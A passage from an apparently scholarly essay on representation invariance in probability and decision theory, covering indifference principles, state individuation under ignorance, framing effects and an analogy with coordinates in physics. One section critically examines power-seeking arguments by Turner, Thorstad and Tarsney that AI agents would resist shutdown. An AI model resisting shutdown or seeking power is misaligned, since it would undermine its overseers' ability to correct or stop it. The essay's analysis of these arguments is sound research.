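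This invariance makes the method less precise. It now allows every way of spreading the 0.5 over the finer states, so animal life may have any probability from 0 to 0.5. A bet that pays 100 on animal life is worth somewhere between 0 and 50, and the agent has no settled preference between it and a sure 20. Jaeger cites a theorem by Jeff Paris showing that no method can have such invariance and always give a single answer, so some loss of precision is unavoidable.

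Small changes in the information can also have large effects. If we learn that the probability of life is at most 0.999, the method assigns it 0.5. If we learn only that it is at most 1, which is no information, there is nothing to divide and the method assigns no probability. Jaeger defends the jump by saying that a constraint also introduces "life" as a concept that the agent has to take into account, besides setting a number.

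That defence is harder to accept when the agent learns something it already believed. Jaeger's agent concludes that life has probability 0.5, so it also accepts that plant life has a probability of at most 0.5. If someone then tells it this, it must distinguish plant life, animal life without plants, and no life in order to express both constraints. Each gets 1/3, so the probability of life rises to 2/3. Under this method, unused vocabulary no longer affects the agent's probabilities, but a statement it already believes can still change them if the statement introduces a new distinction. Jaeger notes that his method doesn't preserve the principle that would forbid this, though it does preserve the rule that information about an unrelated subject should change nothing.

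Paris and his colleague Alena Vencovská reject the demand for this kind of invariance altogether. According to Jaeger, they argue that whether someone speaks of "life" or of "plant or animal life" is itself relevant information. That may be true if a biologist chose the words for a reason, but an agent that just happens to have a larger vocabulary has no such reason.

### Choosing in complete ignorance

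Decision theorists face the same problem when a person has no probabilities for the states. Under the *Laplace rule*, she gives the states equal probabilities and maximises expected utility. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, sets out the difficulty with the utilities below. We can apply them to a hiker who knows nothing about a mountain hut except that it may be open or closed.

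| | Open | Closed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light pack | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Heavy pack with food | 1 | 7 | 4 |

She takes the light pack. Then she realizes that a closed hut might be either locked for the season or demolished, though the difference wouldn't affect her walk. If she treats open, locked and demolished as equally probable, the light pack is worth (8 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 4 and the heavy one (1 + 7 + 7) / 3 = 5, so she takes the heavy one.

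In 1954 the mathematician John Milnor formulated an axiom that forbids this. Under this axiom, adding a duplicate column to a table with one column for each state should not change the ranking of the options. Gustafsson calls the requirement *state-individuation invariance*. He reports that the economist Ken Binmore considers it indispensable, and asks why someone who is completely ignorant should regard duplicated states as different and equally probable.

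Gustafsson replies that the objection would also rule out every plausible alternative to the Laplace rule. Consider three tickets.

| | Open | Locked | Demolished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ticket B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Ticket C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Before the hiker divides "closed", A gives 2 if the hut is open and 1 if it is closed, and B does the reverse. She thinks neither state is more probable, so she should find A and B equally good. By Milnor's axiom, they remain equally good after the split. C is B with the payoffs for "open" and "demolished" swapped, so she should find B and C equally good too. If her preferences are transitive, A is then as good as C. But C is never worse than A, and it is better if the hut is locked.

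The proof uses two more assumptions: adding a third ticket doesn't change how she ranks the other two, and an option that is never worse and sometimes better is preferable. Every well-known rule violates at least one of the proof's conditions. *Maximin*, which ranks options by their worst results, is unaffected by duplicates, but it ranks A and C equally because each pays 1 at worst. *Leximin*, which breaks such ties by comparing the next-worst results, correctly ranks C above A, but it ranks A and B equally before the split and B higher afterwards. Giving equal probabilities to each option's different outcomes, instead of to the states, also ranks A and C equally, because both have the outcomes 1 and 2.

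Gustafsson argues that treating A and B as equally good doesn't already assume equal probabilities, because maximin and the other main rivals to the Laplace rule also treat such pairs as equally good. A better objection is that the hiker may neither prefer one ticket nor find them equally good. Gustafsson sees no rational basis for this, since every reason to favour one ticket is matched by a reason to favour the other. But the proof fails without completeness, the assumption that any two options are comparable, because two gaps in her ranking don't imply that A and C are equally good. An agent that reasons by entailment or by Jaeger's method has such gaps, and it stays invariant by leaving some choices undecided.

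Another remedy would be a principle that settles which states to count. Gustafsson considers treating two states as different if and only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. A possible bet on demolition would then separate "locked" from "demolished". But he admits that the number of states would probably grow enormously, since a possible bet could separate almost any two. He claims only to have shown that the problem isn't peculiar to Laplace, not to have solved it.

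### Carrying a prior across

An agent can still preserve opinions it already has. Halpern and Koller distinguish methods that generate probabilities from bare information from the Bayesian approach, in which an agent has a prior and conditions it on what it observes. Conditioning on either of two sentences that describe the same event has the same effect. The same prior is written differently in different vocabularies. For example, beliefs about an object's position have one formula in terms of distances east and north and another in terms of distance and direction.

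Suppose an agent gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2 and then acquires the three colour words. However it divides the 1/2 among the seven colourful combinations, the bet is worth 50, so the agent still takes the sure 70. It had no earlier preference about a bet on "red" that the division could upset. (An agent that discovers possibilities its old model left out has a harder task, which belongs under awareness growth.)

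A prior also blocks Gustafsson's proof. If the hut is open with probability 0.5, then "locked" and "demolished" share the other 0.5, and the hiker no longer has reason to treat "open" and "demolished" alike. If "locked" and "demolished" each have probability 0.25, A and B are worth 1.5 each and C is worth 1.75, so C correctly ranks above both.

The theorems are therefore a problem for an agent that discards its opinions each time it changes its model and applies the principle of indifference again, but they don't show that an agent must change its preferences when it changes its model. Agents with the same evidence can still differ. One that began with "colourful" takes the sure 70, while one that began with the three colours takes the bet, and both may keep these preferences through every later change of vocabulary.

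Statisticians sometimes try to remove this remaining arbitrariness by choosing a prior that certain transformations leave unchanged. For example, a prior over images might stay the same when the images are rotated or shifted. Halpern and Koller note that in some cases only one distribution meets the requirement, and its supporters then regard it as the right one. But statisticians still have to specify which transformations leave the question the same.

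### What "most" goals favour

The same issue arises in an argument about artificial intelligence. Some researchers expect AI agents to resist being switched off because most goals are easier to achieve by staying on. Without knowing an agent's goals, one can define "most" by treating possible goals equally, much as Laplace treated states.

Take a simple version. An agent can bring about any one of n outcomes, exactly one of which is shutdown, and each outcome is equally likely to be the one it values most. Shutdown is then best for 1 in n goals. If we split shutdown into k variants and again treat all outcomes alike, the share is

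k / (n − 1 + k).

If one of ten outcomes is shutdown and each goal favours a different outcome, 10% of goals favour shutdown. If we instead count eleven ways of being switched off as separate outcomes, 11 of 20 goals do, or 55%. Most goals now favour shutdown rather than staying on, though the agent's abilities are the same.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more sophisticated result in 2021. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, their agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling it. Suppose one action leads to a region that contains a relabelled copy of everything another action makes available, and no third action leads to either region. Then at least as many shuffled assignments favour the action with more options as favour the other.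 Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so at least as many favour entering a room with several states to move among as favour shutdown.

Thorstad objects by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything available in the other rooms, and the theorem now implies that most reward assignments favour going there. Anyone who trusts this count should conclude that we can make AI agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. But if an intelligent agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, the number of states doesn't matter and the counting argument fails.

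Thorstad also asks what we can learn about an actual agent by shuffling its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had them. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. In the same way, an agent that has learned to accept shutdown need not have been lucky. This reply relies on training to steer agents away from harmful goals, and how well it does that is an empirical question. But however well training works, we can't work out how likely it is to produce certain goals just by counting the possible ones.

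Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, states the symmetry assumption explicitly and asks how much depends on it. He takes a fixed, finite set of at least three outcomes and draws a utility function at random. The distribution must be *symmetric*, meaning that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities shuffled among those outcomes. It must also give positive probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small, and zero probability to indifference between all outcomes. These conditions allow an agent to be partial. Clara can favor Ann, as long as an equal partiality for Bob is just as likely.

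Some of Tarsney's results don't need symmetry. If one option lets the agent bring about every lottery over outcomes that another does, and some further ones, it is at least as good by every utility function and better by some. A randomly drawn agent that breaks ties at random is therefore more likely to choose it. Tarsney applies this to survival by supposing that an agent that stays on can sit idle, and so bring about whatever would have happened if it had been switched off. The argument doesn't count goals, so duplicates can't distort it. A finer model could still undermine it, because an idle agent can't bring about the outcome "switched off", and some goals might concern that outcome.

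Tarsney uses symmetry when the larger set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of the smaller set rather than the smaller set itself. The agent is then at least as likely to choose the larger set, and strictly more likely if the copy lies entirely in the larger set's interior. These results depend on which outcomes count as separate. Suppose our distribution over the agent's goals is symmetric across ten outcomes, and we split one of them, shutdown, into eleven variants that the agent always values equally. Shutdown is still best for 10% of goals, but the distribution isn't symmetric across the resulting twenty outcomes, because swapping a variant with a non-shutdown outcome would produce goals that have zero probability. To restore symmetry, we would have to change our opinion about the agent's goals.

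Even for a fixed set of outcomes, symmetry doesn't settle every comparison. Suppose an agent faces ten outcomes and can either eliminate one, leaving the other nine equally probable, or raise one to a probability of 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. If its goals make one outcome worth 0 and the rest worth 1, eliminating the bad outcome has an expected value of 1, and the alternative 11/12. If one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0, elimination has an expected value of 1/9, and the alternative 1/4. A symmetric distribution over goals can put almost all its probability on either kind. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what a randomly drawn agent is likely to choose. Predicting that often requires knowing something about how the agent got its goals.

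He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, and thinks the argument from power would be most informative about agents with a good chance of almost unlimited power. Thorstad likewise wants assumptions about how an agent learns and what it trains on. A forecaster with such evidence can treat her opinion about shutdown as the earlier agent treated "colourful". If she thinks that training will produce an agent that prefers shutdown with probability 0.1, distinguishing eleven ways to switch it off gives her no reason to raise that probability to 0.55.

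## The view that choices may depend on how options are described

In the example of the colourful object, a new vocabulary changed the agent's choice by changing its probabilities. People also choose differently when the same options are described in different but equivalent words, even when the stated probabilities stay the same. Psychologists call this a *framing effect*. Tversky and Kahneman regard such effects as common failures to meet a sound norm. Other writers defend some of the people who show them, and a few economists and computer scientists have built decision theories that allow wording to affect choice.

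### Surgery or radiation

In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 live, and others read how many die.

| Of 100 patients | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
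|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Only 18% of those who read the survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read the mortality figures. Tversky and Kahneman report that the effect was no smaller for experienced physicians or statistically trained business students than for clinic patients. They suggest that radiation's main advantage, that nobody dies during treatment, seems larger when described as a fall in the risk of death from 10% to 0 than as a rise in survival from 90% to 100%.

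The best-known framing experiment concerns a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used different words to describe the same pair of programmes to two groups of students.

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that none are: 28% |
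| Deaths (155 people) | 400 will die: 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die: 78% |

Prospect theory explains the reversal by a *reference point*, the outcome that people treat as neutral. People who read "saved" tend to start from 600 deaths and count gains, while people who read "die" tend to start from no deaths and count losses. Each further life saved or lost changes the value less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of saving n lives is √n and the value of losing n is −√n, and ignore decision weights. Saving 200 for certain is then worth 14.1, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2. Losing 400 for certain is worth −20, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth −16.3. The sure programme therefore has the higher value when the options are described as lives saved, and the gamble has the higher value when they are described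 as deaths.

The result has held up well. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) reports a project that repeated 13 psychological experiments in 36 samples, with 6,344 participants in all. The disease problem was among the ten effects that replicated consistently, and its size was 0.62 standard deviations, according to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (2021). For that later paper, Rachev, Han and colleagues gave the problem to 88,181 people in 47 countries between March and May 2020, and found a larger effect than in ordinary times. They recruited people through social media, and almost three quarters were women, so the sample doesn't represent any country's population, but its size makes chance an unlikely explanation.

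Later studies have generally found a smaller effect than the original study did. For example, *Online panels in social science research* reports that 73.7% of workers on the website Mechanical Turk chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, and 41.0% when they read about deaths. The gap was about 33 percentage points, compared with 50 in 1981.

One objection is that the two wordings may not be equivalent. As the research blog Data Colada explains, David Mandel argues that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On that reading, the sure programme might save more than 200 people in the first version and fewer than 200 in the second, so people could sensibly choose differently. If he is right, the disease problem does not violate invariance, but this gives no reason to accept violations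 elsewhere. The objection is also harder to apply to the surgery figures, which report how many patients out of 100 were alive at a certain date.

### What a speaker's words reveal

When a doctor says that a treatment has a 20% mortality rate, her patient learns the rate and also learns that she chose to mention deaths rather than survival. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that he may reasonably respond to both facts. Two statements are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, but they are *information equivalent* only if a listener can't learn anything relevant to his choice from which one the speaker picked. Sher and McKenzie hold that rationality requires the same choice under two descriptions only when they are information equivalent.

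Their argument uses Bayes' rule for revising probabilities. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 50% chance that the treatment is unusually dangerous. He also thinks that doctors give the mortality rate 60% of the time when a treatment is unusually dangerous and 30% of the time when it isn't, and that they give the survival rate the rest of the time. If his doctor gives the mortality rate, his probability that the treatment is unusually dangerous should rise to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67. If she gives the survival rate, it should fall to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7), or about 0.36.

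Speakers seem more likely to mention an outcome when it has occurred more often than expected. In one experiment, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some dice had five white sides and one black, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of the people with a mostly white die reported how often it had come up black, compared with 36% of those with a mostly black die.

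Listeners also infer from a description how full a glass was before. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one and asked them to pour half the water from the full glass into the empty one. They then asked some people to put "a half-full cup" on a marked square and others to put "a half-empty cup" there. Both glasses now fitted either description, but people chose the glass that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. Their answers to a later questionnaire showed that they hadn't guessed the purpose of the experiment.

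In a third experiment, participants read about a research team and then described it to an imaginary supervisor. They were much more likely to give the success rate of an impressive team than of an incompetent one, although both teams had the same rate. A positive description can therefore work as a mild recommendation, and a listener has some reason to take it into account.

This works best for a patient who is hearing about one unfamiliar treatment. McNeil and colleagues gave people figures for both treatments in the same terms, so for the wording to be informative, it would have to hint at which treatment the speaker preferred. Sher and McKenzie have some preliminary evidence for such hints. They gave people a version of the disease problem that stated both lives saved and deaths, asked which programme they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who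 preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. However, people tended to describe the gamble in a mixture of terms, whereas the usual experiment describes both programmes in the same terms. Sher and McKenzie say they don't yet know how much such hints matter in these problems.

If they are right, the patient who hears about deaths has evidence that the other patient lacks. A redescription has to leave his information unchanged, so he has received more than a redescription, and this defence of his choice requires no exception to representation invariance. It also implies that he should ignore the wording if he knows that a coin toss decided it. Researchers usually assign the wording at random, but their participants have no reason to assume so.

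Some violations of invariance are hard to explain as hints about the options. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, one group considered a game with a 75% chance of ending at once with no prize. Before it began, they had to choose whether, if it continued, they would get a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, and 74% chose the $30. Another group chose between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, which are the same gambles overall, and only 42% chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money. Everyone knew the probabilities and amounts, so it is difficult to see what a speaker could reveal about the prizes by describing the draw in two stages.

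### Macbeth's two descriptions

In *Rational Framing Effects* (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the bolder claim that a person can know that two descriptions apply to the same act, value it differently under each, and still be rational. He says the wording in the disease problem merely primes a response, and he is more interested in frames that draw attention to reasons.

Bermúdez's main example is Shakespeare's Macbeth, who prefers bravely taking the throne to fulfilling his feudal duty to King Duncan, and prefers fulfilling that duty to murdering the king. Macbeth knows that bravely taking the throne and murdering the king are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences *quasi-cyclical*, because they would form an ordinary cycle if Macbeth ranked the act the same under both descriptions. Thinking of the act as bravely taking the throne brings out his ambition, while thinking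 of it as murder brings out his obligations. Someone who considers both descriptions may understand the act better than someone who considers only one.

Bermúdez also thinks people can use frames to control themselves. Someone giving up smoking may find it easier to refuse a cigarette if she thinks of smoking it as throwing away six months of effort. She knows that it is also just one cigarette, and she deliberately chooses the description that helps her.

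These examples show that redescribing an act can help a person notice reasons for or against it, but not that Macbeth should have two preferences. Ambition and loyalty can give him reasons for and against the same act, as happens in most hard decisions. If he can weigh them, he will arrive at one preference; otherwise, it seems more accurate to say that he hasn't settled on a preference than that he has two.

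The theory of Blume and colleagues allows for unsettled preferences. It can represent a person by several utility functions and attribute a preference to her only where they all agree. Blume and colleagues suggest that having several may reflect a lack of confidence in one's tastes, perhaps because one hasn't had time to think them through. Macbeth's utility functions could disagree about whether the throne ranks above duty. He would then have no preference between the two, and there would be no need to give the murder two values.

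The smoker is easier to defend. She may have a settled preference not to smoke, however the choice is described, and use a particular description to help her act on that preference.

### Caring about the words themselves

A third defence is that people can care about the words themselves. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review experiments in which people play simple games for money. They argue that we can't explain the results if a player's utility depends only on how much money each person receives.

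Part of their evidence comes from a game devised by Uri Gneezy, in which one player knows which of two options would earn the other player more and can lie about it for profit. Many people tell the truth even when it costs them money. They choose differently between the same amounts when no lie is involved, so they must care about what they do as well as what everyone gets. Lying and not lying are different acts under any description, so this isn't a framing effect.

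Other experiments change little except the labels. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other turns the proposal down, neither gets anything. People turn down more offers if the experimenter calls turning one down "rejecting the proposer's offer" than if he calls it "reducing the proposer's payoff". In another game, a player chooses between equal payments for three people and unequal payments with a larger total. People are more likely to choose the larger total if it is labelled "more generous" and the equal payments "less generous". They are more likely to choose the equal payments if these are labelled "more fair" and the larger total "less fair".

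We can explain such results in several ways without supposing that anyone values a word for its own sake. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperate at different rates depending on whether the experimenter calls the game "the community game" or "the Wall Street game". A player who hears "community" might expect her partner to cooperate and want to do the same. Labels can also suggest which social norm applies. In the ultimatum experiment, the change in behaviour followed a change in what people thought was morally right. Capraro and colleagues also report conflicting results for one kind of reframing. Some experimenters found that people were more generous when they could take money from another person than when they could give it away, but several others didn't.

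It can be reasonable to care about how an option is described when using the description is part of the act. A person may refuse to sign a statement beginning "I cheated" but accept the same financial penalty under another heading, because her signature would be a confession and other people would treat it as one. It is harder to see why a patient choosing between two operations should care in the same way about the wording of a table that describes them.

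### Options written as programs

Blume and colleagues used programs and tests to represent the reader who didn't know who George Eliot was. They can use the same programs and tests to represent someone whose choices depend on wording.

For the surgery experiment, let the test t₁ be the survival report, which gives the numbers of patients alive after each treatment, and let the test t₂ be the mortality report, which gives the numbers dead. The choice in the survival version is between

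if t₁ then surgery, else a

and

if t₁ then radiation, else a,

where a is any third option, the same in both programs. The programs differ only if t₁ is true, so a preference between them shows which treatment the patient prefers given the survival report. Replacing t₁ with t₂ gives the choice in the mortality version.

To a doctor, t₁ and t₂ are true in the same circumstances. But the patient may treat them as separate claims when forming preferences, which gives four states. The numbers below are one way to represent a patient whose choice reverses.

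| State | Probability | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reports true | 0.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Only the survival report true | 0.3 | 8 | 4 |
| Only the mortality report true | 0.3 | 3 | 7 |
| Neither true | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |

Given the survival report, surgery is worth (0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 8) / 0.5 = 7.6 and radiation 4.8, so she chooses surgery. Given the mortality report, surgery is worth 4.6 and radiation 6.6, so she chooses radiation. She maximises expected utility both times, and within this model she has made no mistake, because the two reports give her different information.

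Now suppose her theory (the claims she takes for granted) implies that k patients out of 100 are alive if and only if 100 − k are dead. This rules out the two middle rows. If her other numbers stay the same, surgery is worth 7 and radiation 6 whichever report she reads.

Cancellation, the main axiom of Blume and colleagues, implies that she must now treat the two wordings alike. (It is stronger than the rule of the same name discussed by Tversky and Kahneman.) The axiom applies to two lists of options of equal length that, in every state her theory allows, lead to the same basic choices, each the same number of times. If she likes each option in the first list, except perhaps the last, at least as much as the option in the same position in the second, then she must like the last option in the second list at least as much as the last in the first.

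Suppose one list contains only the program "if t₁ then surgery, else a" and the other contains only "if t₂ then surgery, else a". If the agent's theory equates t₁ and t₂, both programs lead to surgery in the same states and to a in the others. Each list has only one item, so there are no earlier pairs to check, and the axiom requires her to like the second program at least as much as the first. Swapping the lists gives the reverse, so she is indifferent between the programs. An agent who satisfies the axiom can therefore break invariance only from the modeller's point of view, when the modeller equates two tests that the agent's own theory doesn't.

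Blume and colleagues propose measuring the size of the framing effect by the probability of the states in which the two tests differ, which is 0.6 in the table. But choices among a few programs don't usually determine a unique set of probabilities and utilities. A lower probability for the middle rows and larger differences in utility could also fit this patient's choices, so a researcher couldn't infer the 0.6 from her choices alone.

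They take no position on whether it is irrational to miss such equivalences. Their account is most convincing for complicated claims whose connection is easy to miss. It is less convincing for the physicians who chose between surgery and radiation, since they surely know that if 34 of 100 patients are alive, 66 are dead. To apply the account to them, we have to distinguish what someone takes into account while choosing from what she would accept if asked. The physicians still violate invariance by Tversky and Kahneman's standard, which concerns what people would accept on reflection.

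In this theory, wording matters mainly in the conditions of a program. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based Decisions*, let it matter in the actions too. They write an action as do(φ), which means making the claim φ true. Such a description leaves much open, since "raise the minimum wage to $15" doesn't specify whether any businesses will close. Their agent fills in the rest by moving from the actual state to the closest one in which φ is true, and its preferences show which states it treats as closest. A voter might therefore react differently to "every citizen must receive at least $15 an hour" and "every business owner must pay at least $15 an hour", even if an economist regards them as the same policy. The first might make her think of workers who would earn more, and the second of small firms that would struggle to pay.

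### Descriptions as partitions

The economists David Ahn and Haluk Ergin define a description differently. In their model, as Blume and colleagues explain, it is a partition of a given set of states. The model builds on work by Tversky and Derek Koehler, who concluded that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves.

Ahn and Ergin set out the published version in *Framing Contingencies* (2010). Each event E has a weight ν(E), and its probability under a partition is its share of the total weight:

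P(E) = ν(E) / Σ ν(F),

where the sum runs over all the events F in the partition. If the weight of every event equals the sum of the weights of its parts, the partition makes no difference. If not, dividing an event can change its probability.

An experiment by Eric Johnson and colleagues shows the kind of behaviour this can represent. People were willing to pay more for insurance that covered a hospital stay for any disease or accident than for insurance that covered a stay for any reason. Suppose all hospital stays result from a disease or an accident. Let "a stay for any reason" have weight 1 and "no stay" weight 9, so a stay has probability 0.1. If "disease" has weight 0.8 and "accident" 0.6 when listed separately, the probability of a stay becomes 1.4 / 10.4, or about 0.135. Someone who values a policy at its expected payout would then value one that pays £1,000 for a stay at about £135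 instead of £100.

This is a more specific theory of why listing the causes raises the price. But it can't represent the surgery reversal by giving different probabilities to "34 of 100 are alive" and "66 of 100 are dead", because both descriptions refer to the same states and divide the possibilities in the same way. Blume and colleagues can treat them differently because their agents start with sentences, and the theory introduces states later.

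Ahn and Ergin's agent resembles the prospect theorist who valued a coloured ticket more when its prize was split, but in their model the split changes the probabilities themselves. The model describes how people respond to a list, but following a formula doesn't make their responses reasonable.

### If the frame is part of the outcome

All attempts to excuse framing effects by appealing to what a person cares about face the same problem. If she can count the description as part of the outcome, no preference can violate invariance. Let x be what happens, d the description she was given when she chose it, and u(x, d) her utility for the combination. Whatever she chooses under each description, we can say that she wanted that result under that description. Even the hiker who lost 0.20 on two equivalent tickets could say she paid 0.20 for the wording she liked.

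The table of four states has the same difficulty, since surgery is worth 7, 8 or 3 depending on which reports are true. Blume and colleagues' method allows this because it constructs the outcomes too, so "surgery when only the survival report is true" can be a separate outcome. They acknowledge that it makes sense to interpret the numbers as beliefs and desires only if something outside their theory justifies the chosen set of outcomes.

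The excuse does have to take a particular form in each case, however. Suppose the patient just finds survival figures more pleasant to read. Her utility is then

u(x, d) = v(x) + l(d),

where v is the value of the treatment and l the value of the wording. In the survival version both treatments gain the same l, and it cancels when she compares them. She would prefer the same treatment in both versions. To explain the reversal, she would have to say that survival wording makes surgery better by a larger amount than it makes radiation better. One can imagine someone who feels that way, but few of the people in the experiment would be likely to offer it as their reason.

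The philosopher John Broome proposed a general restriction in *Weighing Goods* (1991). His example is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay when he could have gone to the mountains. His preferences seem to be circular.

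Maurice can reply that "home" covers two outcomes. Staying at home after turning down Rome is merely restful, while staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. He prefers the restful stay to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to the cowardly stay, so his preferences aren't circular. But anyone with circular preferences could make a similar reply by adding the rejected alternative to each outcome. Transitivity would then not rule out any set of choices between pairs of options.

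Broome proposes that we treat outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If avoiding cowardice is a good reason for Maurice to prefer one case of staying home to the other, he has three consistent preferences among four outcomes. If it isn't, both cases count as the same outcome and his preferences are intransitive.

In the surgery experiment, nobody has a good reason to prefer a treatment after which 34 of 100 patients are alive to one after which 66 are dead. Under the rule, the two descriptions therefore refer to one outcome, and someone who chooses differently because of the wording violates invariance. The person who refuses to sign "I cheated" may treat her two penalties as different outcomes, because a confession has a meaning that the fine alone lacks. Macbeth would have to show a good reason to prefer taking the throne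 to murdering the king, which is difficult because the two are one act with the same consequences.

But to apply the rule we have to know which preferences are rational, and we may disagree about that. Suppose one shop charges £100 and takes off £3 for cash, while another charges £97 and adds £3 for cards. Card customers pay £100 at either shop, but some find the surcharge unfair and prefer the first. If their resentment is reasonable, the two payments are different outcomes; otherwise, these customers have let a label influence them. The axioms of decision theory can't settle this, because we have to decide how to list the outcomes before applying them.

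Critics therefore object that Broome brings in judgements about what is worth wanting, while they think decision theory should judge only whether a person's preferences fit together. Broome accepts that his view relies on such judgements. In *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993), he argues against those who hold that reason requires consistent preferences but never tells us what to prefer. If reason places no limits on which differences a person may care about, he argues, consistency hardly limits her choices. Anyone who wants consistency to limit choices must accept that reason sometimes requires a person to be indifferent between two things.

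A less demanding option is to let each person decide which differences matter to her, but to require her to apply that decision consistently. This is close to Tversky and Kahneman's own standard. The customer who objects to surcharges can say so in advance and then apply her view to other shops. A physician who agrees that the survival and mortality tables contain the same information can't then appeal to the difference between them to defend her choice.

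This version needs fewer judgements about what is worth wanting, but it is easier to satisfy. It gives no grounds for criticising someone who sincerely cares about the difference between "34 alive" and "66 dead" and thinks the difference favours one treatment over the other. Broome can say that she has no good reason to care, but someone who rejects his rule can only ask her to think again or check whether she applies the same preference elsewhere.

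## The comparison with coordinates in physics

Physicists also have to decide when two descriptions are of the same situation, and their treatment of coordinates looks like a model for decision theory. Coordinates are numbers that label places and times. If one surveyor measures from a gate and another from a well, they give the same tree different coordinates, though the tree hasn't moved. Physicists therefore expect a law of nature to hold whichever coordinates they use.

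Take a ball rolling along a straight track without friction. If x is its distance from the gate and t is the time, it obeys

d²x/dt² = 0,

which means that its velocity never changes. If we measure from a point three metres further back, so that x' = x + 3, the same equation holds for x'. It also holds in feet. But suppose we measure from a train that starts at the gate and accelerates alongside the track at a rate a. Then x' = x − ½at², and d²x'/dt² = −a. The simple equation works only in some coordinates. An equation is *generally covariant* if it keeps its form in all smooth coordinate systems, including accelerating ones.

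Albert Einstein presented generally covariant equations for gravity in November 1915, at the end of his search for general relativity. According to Norton's *General covariance, gauge theories, and the Kretschmann objection*, one reason Einstein wanted such equations was his view that the physical content of a theory consists of coincidences, such as a pointer meeting a mark on a scale. Changing coordinates relabels the place and time of each coincidence but doesn't change which coincidences occur. A law that held only in certain coordinate systems would therefore rest on a distinction that no physical fact supports.

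### New labels and moved stoves

A *passive* change gives new coordinates to the same situation, while an *active* change keeps the coordinates and produces a different situation. Suppose a stove stands 1 metre from the door of a long hut, where the air is 30°C, and the air 4 metres from the door is 15°C. If we start measuring from a point 3 metres outside the door, the stove's position becomes 4, so the temperature we assign to position 4 must change from 15°C to 30°C. In general, T'(x') = T(x), where x and x' are the old and new coordinates of the same point, and T and T' give the temperature in those coordinates. This is the transport condition, with temperature in place of utility.

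Suppose we instead leave the tape measure where it was and move the stove 3 metres further into the hut. The air at position 4 again reaches 30°C, and the same formula gives the new temperatures, but anyone sleeping by the door will be colder.

The symmetry condition, U(π(w)) = U(w), requires an agent to value a situation equally before and after an active change. A hiker whose bed is by the door violates it when she prefers the stove at 1 metre, and physics gives her no reason to change that preference. Physicists do look for symmetry in laws. Heat spreads in the same way at both ends of the hut, so if the laws permit a stove at one end, they permit it at the other. It doesn't follow that both ends are equally warm. A utility function assigns a number to each state much as a temperature map assigns one to each place, so the comparison supports transport for utilities but not symmetry.

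There is an exception when an active change makes no physical difference. If we moved the stove, the hut, the hiker and everything else in the universe three metres in the same direction, no measurement could detect it. General relativity raises a harder version, which Norton explains with Einstein's "hole argument". Starting from one solution of the equations, we can smoothly rearrange all the physical fields inside one region of space and time, the hole, and leave everything outside it unchanged. The result is another solution because the equations are generally covariant. If the two solutions described different situations, the difference would be unobservable, and even complete knowledge of everything outside the hole would not determine what happens inside. The standard view is that both solutions represent the same situation.

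In such a case w and π(w) are the same situation, so the argument that one situation must have one value does require U(π(w)) = U(w). But Norton emphasises that mathematics alone can't show that two solutions represent the same situation. Showing this took an argument about observation and determinism. A similar conclusion about preferences would need its own argument, and so would McFadzean's comparison, summarised in *From Parfit to Invariance*, between the word "me" and an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

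### Kretschmann's objection

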